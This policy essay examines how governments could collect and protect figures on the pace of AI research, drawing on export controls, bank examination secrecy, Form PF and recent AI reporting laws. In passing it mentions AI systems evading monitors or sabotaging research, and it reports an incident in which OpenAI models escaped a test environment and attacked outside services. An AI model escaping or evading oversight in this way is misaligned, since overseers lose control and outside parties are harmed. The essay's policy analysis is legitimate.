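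METR's finding that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times faster than before describes a result and gives no instructions. In its guide, BIS says that information on an item's basic function is not technology, and that a specification giving only size, weight and performance requirements probably isn't either. A growth rate is further from being technology than such a specification is, because it doesn't describe a particular product.

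Secrecy alone doesn't make information "technology" under the EAR, though one remark in the preamble to the 2016 rule might seem to suggest it does. BIS wrote that a "fairly reliable test" of whether the EAR cover a technology is whether its holder would readily share it with competitors. Most AI companies would not readily share their compute split, and some would keep their growth rate secret too. But BIS was explaining why it would exempt only non-proprietary descriptions of systems. The test helps to show which technology the EAR cover, but it doesn't turn every business secret into technology. For example, a customer list is secret but can't be used to build a chip.

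A **count of safety incidents** is not technology, for the same reason that the growth rate is not. A full incident report might contain technology, for example if it explained how engineers changed the training code to stop a model from evading its monitors.

The EAR therefore draw roughly the same line as that between method details and progress metrics. Cases in the middle are arguable because a company can use the same number both to measure its progress and to design its next model. A company can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an advisory opinion, but under the bureau's rules on the scope of the EAR, the company may not rely on the answer as a determination that the regulations cover the item.

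### Can a company publish its way out?

Even a fact that clearly counts as technology is no longer subject to the EAR once it is public. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology and software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is putting it in a public library or presenting it at a conference that any qualified person may attend and where the audience may take notes. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to a journal's editors, including foreign ones, if the author intends it to become public once accepted.

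Some commenters on the 2016 rule thought it made the EAR too easy to escape. One observed that technology subject to the EAR would apparently stop being subject to them once it was published. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the rule didn't say how long the material had to stay up. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the definition of "published" and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR.

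So a company can remove a fact from export control by publishing it, and needs no license to publish. BIS's guide says the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". A company might need a license to email a training recipe to one engineer in Beijing, but not to post it publicly online. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could apparently have escaped the June order by letting anyone download Fable 5's weights, though the government probably did not want that.

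Showing the recipe to a few partners under a confidentiality agreement does not count as publication, and publishing it later would not excuse an earlier unlicensed export. Other laws and contracts still apply after publication. When a commenter pointed out that the definition did not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner, BIS agreed and said other laws covered such cases. An employee who leaked a recipe might therefore free it from export control and still be liable for stealing a trade secret.

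### Research that a company means to publish

Section 734.8 exempts the results of fundamental research in science, engineering or mathematics even before they become public. The researchers must intend to publish the results and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition of fundamental research comes from a 1985 presidential directive.

This applies to companies as well as universities. AI companies often review papers before release, and a short delay to protect patent rights does not make the results subject to the EAR. If the company is deciding whether to keep the results as a trade secret, however, they are subject to the EAR until the company clears them for publication without restriction. Its researchers can then discuss them with a foreign colleague, even before the paper appears.

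According to BIS's guide, if researchers voluntarily remove a method from a paper because of security concerns, that method becomes subject to the EAR, while the rest of the paper does not. They thus take on a legal duty they could have avoided by publishing everything. The duty would usually be light at present, because most AI methods are probably EAR99, but it would be much heavier if BIS added those methods to its control list.

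Results held back temporarily qualify as fundamental research again once all restrictions on publishing them have ended. Work still counts as intended for publication if researchers voluntarily submit it to the US government for review and then release it in line with the outcome.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. If a company gives a university team a secret recipe and keeps the right to stop the team from publishing it, the recipe remains subject to the EAR. A growth rate shared on the same terms would not be, because it isn't technology.

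### What an interim control would change

BIS can put an emerging technology that is not on the list into 0Y521, the EAR's holding category, while deciding on a permanent classification. BIS could use 0E521, the part of that category for technology, to control a reinforcement-learning recipe, and perhaps the coefficients and detailed compute splits that go with it. The company would then need a license for releases that previously needed none.

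But a temporary listing changes only whether technology needs a license, not what counts as technology, so METR's 1.9 figure and a count of incidents would stay outside the EAR. To cover them, BIS would have to rewrite the definition, and would probably have to argue in court that Congress meant export law to cover information that doesn't help anyone make, use or repair anything.

A listing would not stop publication either, because section 734.7 applies to listed technology too. BIS would have to write an exception to that section, as it has for some encryption software and, since 2020, for certain files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver. The closest AI equivalent is a file of model weights, which a computer can also use directly. A written recipe is more like a scientific paper, and a rule requiring researchers to get a license before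 publishing one would face much stronger free-speech objections.

### The Dutch bird flu paper

The Netherlands has required an export license for a scientific paper. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a meeting in Malta that his team had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets have similar airways to humans, so critics feared that someone could use the work to start a pandemic, while Fouchier thought it could help prevent one.

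The American debate over the project surprised the Dutch government, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). The government saw an export license as its only legal instrument, so it told Fouchier to get one before sending his manuscript to the journal *Science*. No European country had made such a demand before. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he could have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. He applied under protest, and the government granted the license on April 27, 2012, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

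Erasmus went to court anyway, as a matter of principle. In September 2013, judges in Haarlem ruled for the government, holding that publishing without a license would have broken European rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Under the ruling, similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a license, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted.

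In summer 2015, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that decision. According to Arms Control Law, the court held that there was no case to hear, because Fouchier had applied for the license and received it. It therefore didn't decide whether the government had been right to demand a license.

The team had already announced its main result at the Malta meeting, and the government's demand concerned the manuscript, which explained how the team had produced the virus. An AI company's growth rate is comparable to the result announced in Malta, and its training recipe to the manuscript. Under section 734.7, however, an American company could send even the recipe to a foreign journal without a license if it intended the journal to publish it.

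Because Fouchier complied with the demand, he also never got a final ruling on whether it was lawful. If the United States ever required a license to publish AI research, a company that got one might find it just as hard to challenge the requirement afterward. To get a ruling, it might have to sue before applying, or publish without a license and risk prosecution.

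## Bank examination secrecy and Form PF as models

Export law can stop a company from passing on a training recipe, but it doesn't make the company tell the government anything. Financial regulation requires banks and investment funds to give officials information that could badly damage the firms if it leaked, and then restricts who else may see it. American regulators collect much of this information through bank examinations, which produce *confidential supervisory information* (CSI), and through *Form PF*, a confidential report that advisers to private funds must file.

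### Examiners and their findings

Three federal agencies examine most American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). According to the Federal Reserve, a large bank has a dedicated team of examiners who meet its managers and read its internal risk reports. Some examinations cover the same subject at several banks so that examiners can compare the banks.

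The examiners rate each bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk on one scale, known as CAMELS, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They also issue formal findings on what the bank must fix, the most urgent of which require immediate attention.

The Federal Reserve's rule, in the eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), treats nearly all of this as confidential supervisory information (CSI), which covers non-public information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains while supervising a bank, and anything derived from it. A sentence in the bank's own memo is CSI if it would reveal an examiner's view. Documents the bank wrote for its own business are not CSI while they stay in its files, but the Federal Reserve's copies are.

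Under section 261.20, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, confidential supervisory information (CSI) "remains the property of the Board" of the Federal Reserve. Nobody who holds it may disclose it without written permission from the Board's general counsel, unless the rule makes an exception. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) lets a bank share CSI with its directors, officers and employees for business purposes, and with outside lawyers and auditors who need it for their work.

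Under a similar rule, an AI lab could publish its own estimate that its research had doubled in speed, but not an examiner's opinion that the estimate was too low. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report was that kind of opinion, and the public would probably never have read it if METR had been a bank examiner.

### Courts, Congress and other agencies

When someone sues a bank and asks for its examination records, only the regulator can invoke the *bank examination privilege*. Presnell on Privileges (2013), a legal blog, describes a ruling by Judge Shira Scheindlin that the privilege belongs to the regulator, which must show that it applies. The bank also can't waive the regulator's secrecy by cooperating with the court. In one case, a judge wanted to inspect 12 years of examination reports in private, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told the bank's lawyers not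 to hand them over.

The bank-examination privilege covers the regulator's opinions and recommendations, along with the bank's responses, but not plain facts. If a document mixes the two, the regulator should black out the opinions and release the rest, according to Presnell on Privileges' *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (III)* (2022). A judge can order disclosure of the opinions for good cause. Applied to AI, the privilege would protect an examiner's view that a lab was moving too fast, but a plaintiff could obtain the lab's growth rate unless another rule protected it.

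Congress has better access, because FOIA's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold records from it. It can also send investigators. The House Financial Services Committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to study three banks that failed in spring 2023. GAO's staff read examination documents and summaries of examiners' meetings, then published the important findings in *Bank Financial Disclosures* (2026), more than three years after the failures.

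Regulators can share confidential supervisory information (CSI) with each other, and the Federal Reserve can disclose it at its own discretion. In 2023, the Federal Reserve's inspector general published a separate review of one of the bank failures.

### Candor, bank runs and Silicon Valley Bank

Defenders of this secrecy argue that bankers will speak frankly to examiners only if the conversation stays private. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation's Bulletin, criticizes how the privilege works but accepts that publicity could make both sides less candid. Defenders also argue that bad news can cause a run, in which depositors withdraw their money faster than the bank can raise cash. A run can destroy even a solvent bank. In 1986, a federal court in Tennessee worried that disclosure might "unduly undermine confidence in the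 bank" (quoted in Dorsey's *The Bank Examination Privilege*, 2017).

Silicon Valley Bank is a hard test for both arguments. It had 31 open findings when it failed on March 10, 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. The oldest dated from June 2019. Six from November 2021 concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who wanted their money. The bank could not legally tell its depositors or shareholders about any of them.

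Secrecy didn't prevent a run on the bank. On March 8, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. Together these sums were about 85% of the bank's deposits.

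The candor argument is a little stronger, because examiners learned a great deal. But the bank was not always frank. In April 2022, it changed an assumption about its deposits, which made its exposure to interest rates look smaller without reducing it. Examiners told the bank in November that its interest rate model was unreliable.

The larger failure was that the examiners acted slowly on what they knew. They did not downgrade the bank between 2017 and August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement to make the bank fix its problems, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed a culture of consensus, a habit of waiting for more evidence, and pressure to reduce the burden on banks. Secrecy probably made delay easier, since outsiders could not ask why the problems remained unresolved.

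Publication might have helped or hurt, depending on what the regulators published and when. The ratings would have misled people, because in August 2022 the bank still had a satisfactory rating for liquidity and the highest possible rating for capital. The liquidity findings would have been more useful. If depositors had seen them in November 2021, before interest rates rose, some might have withdrawn their money gradually, and the bank might have had time to fix its problems. Publishing the same findings in early 2023 could have started the run sooner.

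The banks could also have disclosed breaches of their own risk limits without anyone releasing CSI. GAO found that all three failed banks had exceeded their internal limits for interest rate or liquidity risk in 2021 or 2022, and that none disclosed this in its annual filings. One of the four surviving companies that GAO studied for comparison did disclose a small breach and explained why it had decided not to act. The failed banks' silence about their limits was therefore largely a choice. The value of investors' holdings in the three banks fell from about $43 billion to less than $100 million.

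Sharing the findings in confidence with a trusted outsider didn't produce a public warning either. KPMG audited all three banks, and examiners met with it at least quarterly and told it about some of their concerns. All three banks failed within months of receiving clean audit opinions. Auditors check accounts and don't predict failures, so this is weak evidence against KPMG. But it is a reason to be cautious about AI oversight that relies on evaluators who see secret findings and publish only a brief conclusion.

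After the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) released more than two dozen confidential documents about the bank. It did not need the bank's consent because CSI belongs to the regulator. An AI regulator with the same power could explain an accident, but the public would need a warning before it happened.

The fear of runs applies only weakly to AI. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases study of 2023 bank failures* (2026) reports that depositors with large uninsured sums were far more likely to run than insured retail customers. An AI lab has no depositors, and although bad news could lower its share price or make it harder to raise money, its computers would keep working. The candor argument applies more strongly, since researchers may say more about bottlenecks and failed tests to an examiner than they would in public.

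### The 2026 changes to bank secrecy

In July 2026, the three agencies changed how they handle banks' most sensitive data. They will limit how much of it examiners send and store, and will sometimes review it at the bank instead, according to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh 2026). They also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if a breach exposes its information. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape 2026) points out that this promise is in an unenforceable memo, while a binding rule requires banks to report serious breaches to the agencies within 36 hours.

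Reviewing data on site would suit AI labs well. If an official reads a training recipe on the lab's own computer and takes no copy, the agency has no copy that a hacker could steal or a journalist could request under FOIA, although the official's notes would still be government records.

Two agencies have also proposed relaxing their bans on disclosure. The FDIC's board approved a proposal on June 25, described in Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). The OCC followed in August with *Bank Supervision* (2026), and took comments until October 5. The OCC's version would:

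- let banks publish some CSI without asking first, if they met certain conditions;
- let a bank share CSI with another federal agency unless the OCC objected, within 15 days for the other two bank regulators and 30 for the rest;
- allow trade associations to receive anonymized CSI and publish combined results;
- drop the current rule's suggestion that unauthorized disclosure could lead to criminal penalties;
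- end heightened protection after 25 years.

Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* gives the terms for agencies and trade associations, and ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports the 25-year limit. That limit would be useless for AI, but the proposal to let banks publish is more relevant because it suggests a regulator can protect frank conversation without completely silencing the company.

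### What private funds report

Form PF is a report on hedge funds, private equity funds and other funds that don't sell shares to the general public. Congress required such reports in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. Peirce (2026), a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says their main aim is to inform the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The council brings together the heads of the financial regulators to look for risks to the whole financial system.

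An adviser registered with the SEC must file Form PF if it manages at least $150 million in private funds. Most advisers file once a year, but those with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file quarterly. Filers report information such as the assets they manage, how much they borrow, what they trade, and how much they could lose if a trading partner failed.

Large hedge fund advisers must also report certain events within 72 hours. PolicyRisk's *SEC and CFTC Ease Up on Investment Adviser Paperwork Burdens* lists several triggers, including a fund's failure to meet a margin call (a lender's demand for more collateral), its inability to pay investors who want their money back, a suspension of such payments for more than five business days in a row, and an "operations event", meaning a serious disruption to the fund's critical operations. Private equity advisers report some events quarterly.

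The Investment Advisers Act, as amended by Dodd-Frank, makes Form PF filings confidential. It exempts them from FOIA and requires any agency that receives them from the SEC to keep them confidential too. The SEC may not withhold them from Congress if Congress agrees to keep them confidential. The SEC publishes quarterly statistics that combine many funds, and rounds or masks some figures to protect individual filers.

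Form PF's secrecy binds the officials who receive the report but, unlike CSI rules, leaves the adviser free to tell investors the same facts. Form PF's approach seems the better starting point for AI progress information, because it would protect a lab that reported honestly and leave it free to warn the public.

Form PF has been hard to update, however. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which share responsibility for part of the form, adopted more detailed requirements in February 2024 and have since postponed them four times. The compliance date is now July 1, 2027, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), and advisers may use the older form until then. FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline* reports that when the agencies announced the third delay, Caroline Crenshaw,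 then an SEC commissioner, accused them of stalling until they could undo the changes.

In April 2026, the SEC and CFTC proposed cutting back Form PF. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) would raise the filing threshold to $1 billion and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers to $10 billion. Proskauer's *SEC and CFTC Propose Rollback of Form PF Requirements* gives the agencies' estimate that almost half of filers would no longer have to file, while the rest would manage about 94% of private fund assets. The proposal would also remove margin defaults and inability to pay investors as triggers for reports, and end the quarterly event reports for private equity.

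### A filing on AI research speed

An AI version could combine the two systems, with a regular form that labs fill in themselves and examiners who check it.

| Part | Form PF | AI research filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Advisers with at least $150 million in private funds | Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power |
| Routine figures | Assets, borrowing and exposure to trading partners | Rate of progress with its margin of error, split of computing power between safety and capabilities, and share of research AI does unaided |
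| How often | Yearly, or quarterly for large hedge fund advisers | Quarterly |
| Urgent reports | Within 72 hours of a listed event | Within 72 hours of a listed event |
| Who sees it | SEC, CFTC, the stability council and, on agreed terms, Congress | A technical agency, a small council of security and economic officials and, on agreed terms, Congress |
| What the public sees | Combined statistics | A combined figure, if it does not expose one lab |

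Four events might justify an urgent report:

1. The lab's estimate of its pace of progress reaches twice an agreed baseline.
2. A new model beats the lab's own forecast by a wide margin that extra computing power cannot explain.
3. An AI system evades its monitors or sabotages research.
4. The lab lets AI start large training runs without human approval.

The first trigger shows why reportable events are harder to define for AI than for funds. A fund either meets a margin call or it doesn't, but the pace of AI progress has to be estimated. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was just under double the earlier rate, but its range extended well above double. Under a rule based on the central estimate, Anthropic would have had nothing to report, and a lab near the threshold could choose assumptions that kept its estimate below it. The trigger could instead apply when the upper end of a lab's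 range reaches double the earlier rate. Labs would then file some false alarms, but these would do little harm if the reports stayed confidential.

Vague triggers cause trouble in Form PF too. The 2026 proposal would narrow the definition of an operations event and clear up confusion over whether advisers must sometimes report in less than 72 hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026). An AI form should probably set a single deadline, counted from the moment a named officer learns of the event.

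Examiners would matter because a form contains only what the company enters. A bank can't drop part of an examination the way Anthropic dropped METR's check on its computing power. But Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could insist on a full examination and still acted too late, so an AI law should also say what officials must do with an urgent report. It could require them to answer within two weeks and send Congress a list of findings still unresolved after 90 days.

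The agency would need to revise the form much faster than the SEC and CFTC have revised Form PF. A metric that is useful this year could be obsolete before a three-year rulemaking ends. Congress could set the filing duty and the confidentiality rules in the statute and let the agency change the list of metrics every six months after consulting labs and outside researchers.

### Why a total can expose one lab

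Chan and colleagues suggested industry-wide totals for AI. Such totals work well for private funds because there are thousands of funds, but only a few labs are at the frontier of AI, and each could subtract its own number from a total to narrow down the others' numbers.

Suppose four labs report how much computing power they devote to research that AI carries out. Their figures are 100, 80, 15 and 5 units, and the regulator publishes only the total, 200. The second lab can subtract its own 80 and learn that no other lab used more than 120 units. That limit is only 20% above the largest lab's true figure of 100.

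Statistical agencies guard against this with the *p% rule*. A total fails the rule if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within *p* percent. The greatest danger is normally that the second-largest contributor will work out the largest, so the test needs only two quantities. If *x* is the largest figure and *R* is the sum of everything except the top two, the total is unsafe when:

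*R* < (*p*/100) × *x*

Here *R* is 15 + 5 = 20. If the regulator sets *p* at 25, the threshold is 25, so the total fails and the regulator shouldn't publish it. At *p* = 15, the total would pass. When choosing *p*, the regulator must judge how close a rival's guess can safely be.

Small changes to the example make a big difference:

| Case | What the second-largest firm is left with | Error in its estimate of the largest |
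|---|---|---|
| Four labs: 100, 80, 15 and 5 | 120 | 20% |
| The second and third labs pool their figures | 105 | 5% |
| Only the top two labs file | 100 | None |
| 5,000 funds: 100, 80, and 4,998 others at 1 each | 5,098 | 4,998% |

In the fund industry, small firms' figures hide those of large firms in published totals. Exempting small AI developers, as the proposed Form PF thresholds would exempt smaller fund firms, would save them paperwork and lose little information. But it would also remove the figures that hide those of the leading developers. If only two developers filed, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly.

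Information from outside the filing makes it even easier to estimate another lab's figure. If the largest lab announces its 100 units in a securities filing, anyone can subtract that from the total. The third lab can also subtract its own 15 and estimate the second lab's 80 units at 85.

The rule can also make growth rates seem safer to publish than they are. Suppose four labs are progressing at 3, 2, 1.3 and 1.3 times their old pace, and the regulator publishes the average, 1.9. The second lab multiplies by four and subtracts its own figure, which leaves 5.6 for the other three. If that is treated as an ordinary total, publishing the average seems safe, because the two slowest labs account for 2.6 of the 5.6. But the second lab can reasonably assume that no rival has slowed down, which puts each of the two slowest labs at 1 or more. The fastest lab can then be at no more than 3.6, which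 is again only 20% too high.

The average is also a poor guide for the public. Readers who see an average of 1.9 would not know that one lab has tripled its pace, which is what an overseer would most want to find out.

### Ranges, delays and indices

Publishing a range instead of an exact total makes it harder for a lab to work out its rivals' use by subtracting its own. If the regulator says only that the four labs used between 150 and 250 units, a lab that used 80 can conclude only that the other three together used between 70 and 170. But a wide range may hide an important change. A band of 1.5 to 2.5 times the old pace would not show whether the industry's pace had more than doubled. The regulator could set the bands' boundaries at the thresholds that matter for policy, but a move between bands would then be news in itself, because it would show that the industry had crossed a threshold.

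**Delay** makes what a rival can calculate from the figures less useful, though no harder to calculate. A rival who learns in July how another lab divided its computing power in January may find that both have since changed their plans. Officials could receive the figures at once while the public waited six months. The public would then learn of a dangerous acceleration six months late, so the regulator would need the power to publish early.

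An index shows how a total changes without revealing the amounts. The regulator could call the first quarter's total 100 and report the next as 130. A lab that doesn't know the original total can't subtract its own figure to work out the rest. This protection is fragile because anyone who learns the total for one quarter can convert the whole series back into units. An index dominated by one lab would also closely track that lab's progress.

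A regulator could combine these methods. A delayed index published in broad bands would be fairly safe for labs, but it would tell the public little about any one of them. Knowing a lab's overall pace of progress gives a rival little help in copying its methods, so for that measure the regulator may do better to publish a band for each named lab. This would reveal more than an average does about the lab that most needs watching, and an average of only four companies can't reliably conceal their individual figures anyway.

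## Confidential reporting in AI law

The largest AI companies already send California confidential reports on the dangers of their internal use of AI, but these reports don't cover the speed of AI progress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

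Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or escaping human control.

### California and New York

Only staff with a specific need to know may read the quarterly summaries, which SB 53 exempts from California's public records law. The office may pass reports of safety incidents to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. That permission does not mention the summaries, so they will probably stay within the office, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes than for studying AI.

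The exemption protects only the state's copy, so the company may still publish the same facts, as with Form PF. Each large developer publishes other documents, mainly a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model. A company may redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original text for five years, though it does not have to show the original to the state.

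New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The summaries will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and so has long experience of keeping companies' secrets. The public will see the companies' frameworks and a yearly report from the office.

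Both states also require companies to report certain safety incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. IFP says neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Under SB 53, a loss of control is an incident only if it causes death or injury.

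### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary *Code of Practice*. Those that sign it give the AI Office a report on each model they put on the European market. The most relevant requirement, which Charnock and colleagues quote, is that the report describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. This requirement comes closer to covering research automation than anything in SB 53.

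Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep the information companies give them confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still share it with each other and with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements, so a figure sent to the Commission could lawfully reach several governments. Article 78 also keeps the exceptions in EU trade-secret law for journalism and for exposing misconduct.

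The company may publish its own report, but the Code requires only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The company may also remove sensitive commercial information.

The Act requires reports only on models that a company puts on the market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. A lab that sped up its research with a model it never sold in Europe might not have to report on that model.

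### The FRONTIER Act

No federal law requires reports like these, and the federal review of new models is voluntary, under a framework that officials have kept mostly secret. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a mandatory system in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive two kinds of confidential report:

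- **Quarterly summaries** of catastrophic risk from internal use, from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
- **Incident reports** within 72 hours, from any developer of a frontier model. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The bill counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered OpenAI's July escape. Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the bill, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Yet under the bill, the company's report would go to the Commerce Department in confidence. From 2028, Congress and the President would get a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about incidents.

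The Under Secretary would have to limit access to people with a specific need to know, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive both kinds of report. The companies could still publish the same facts themselves. They would have to publish frameworks and audit results, and describe and justify any redactions. Unlike in California, they would have to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so at least one official could check whether a redaction was reasonable.

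The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed *independent verification organization*, which would report on them at least every six months. The bill exempts these reports from FOIA, but the section that creates the quarterly summaries and incident reports contains no exemption. Unless another part of the act supplies one, the Commerce Department would have to justify withholding those documents as confidential commercial information.

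Even the exemption for verifiers' reports may be flawed, because it refers only to FOIA as a whole, and new secrecy laws must cite Exemption 3 specifically. The state attorneys general add another risk, because if the Commerce Department refused a journalist's request, the journalist could try a state's public records law instead.

The bill would also override much of the state system. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as laws the bill would override. But the bill has not moved quickly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee session to consider it with new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House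 Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in June. According to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters, he thought a separate bill on reporting might win support from both parties and pass faster. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the same committee, with Moran as its only sponsor.

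The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the only one of these measures that makes research automation a reporting trigger in its own right. A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This duty would apply only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that the capability could have serious implications for national security or public safety. It would cover models that the department designates by regulation, whether or not the developer has released them.

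The word "unprompted" could defeat much of the reporting requirement's purpose. AI speeds up research at a lab mostly because researchers give it tasks, and a company could argue that a model following instructions doesn't count. If the department rejected that reading, every leading lab might have to report immediately, since their models already do much of the research work. The bill requires further reports when there is important new information, but it doesn't require a company to say how fast its research is moving.

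The protections are much stronger than those in the FRONTIER Act's reporting section. The bill cites FOIA's Exemption 3 and also blocks disclosure under state and local law. The Commerce Department could share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, which would have to follow the same rules. The department would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders about a report of imminent or continuing serious harm. The ten include the chairs of six committees but not those committees' senior minority members.

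Under the bill, officials could not use a report to regulate the company that sent it, or to bring an enforcement action except over the reporting duty itself. They could, however, use it to respond to a risk. The restriction might encourage candor, but the exception would leave officials unsure what they could do. If a lab reported that its research had sped up sharply, an order to slow down might count as a response to a risk or as forbidden regulation. The bill would give the public no information, although the company could publish its report.

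### How close the rules come to research speed

| Rule | Closest duty | Why it could miss a jump in research speed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Quarterly summary of risk from internal use | The company decides whether speed matters to the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Description of how the company uses a model to develop others | It describes use, not pace, and covers models headed for the market |
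| FRONTIER Act | Quarterly summary and, for the largest developers, outside verification | The bill defines risk by deaths, injuries and damage |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report that a model can speed up AI research | It asks about an ability, not a rate, and may exclude work done on instruction |

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what companies should disclose about their internal use of AI. A careful company might report how fast its AI is progressing in a quarterly summary, because faster progress leaves less time to test safeguards, but another could leave this out and still comply. A regulator could therefore receive summaries from every lab and still be unable to tell which labs were speeding up.

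### Who should see the figures

IFP favors voluntary publication partly because it would let outside experts model the trends, publish forecasts and improve work on alignment and security. A confidential report reaches only officials, and IFP thinks the government currently lacks the institutions to keep up with technical developments. But a company could choose not to publish its research speed, and then neither the public nor the government would see it. A duty to report it confidentially would at least guarantee that the government did.

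Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a high-level account of their internal AI use and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The confidential details would include how much computing power goes to running internal models, because a visible shift toward internal research could push rivals to do the same. Some sensitive facts could become public after a short delay.

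The paper gives priority to four disclosures that it considers useful and fairly safe:

1. What worrying behavior a company monitors its models for, and how it would respond.
2. How its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones.
3. What safeguards it applies to internal models.
4. What share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

The fourth is a good progress metric. If the share fell from 90% to 40% in a year, people would learn that AI was taking over the work, but not how the company trains its models. The list does not include the speed of progress itself.

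Secrecy is easier to justify for candid self-criticism. Charnock and colleagues note that a company forced to publish its weaknesses may avoid looking for them. But they admit that outsiders will struggle to verify a report without access to the models. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, partly because published frameworks leave a record that others can check. That argument is much weaker for confidential summaries, since hardly anyone can compare them with what the company says elsewhere.

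OpenAI has proposed something close to a duty to report research speed. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) called for companies to give CAISI measurements of *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI accelerating its own development. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would check the measurements, and CAISI would advise policymakers. The public would get frameworks and reports explaining how companies track this progress, with trade secrets redacted. OpenAI does not say that the measurements themselves should be public.

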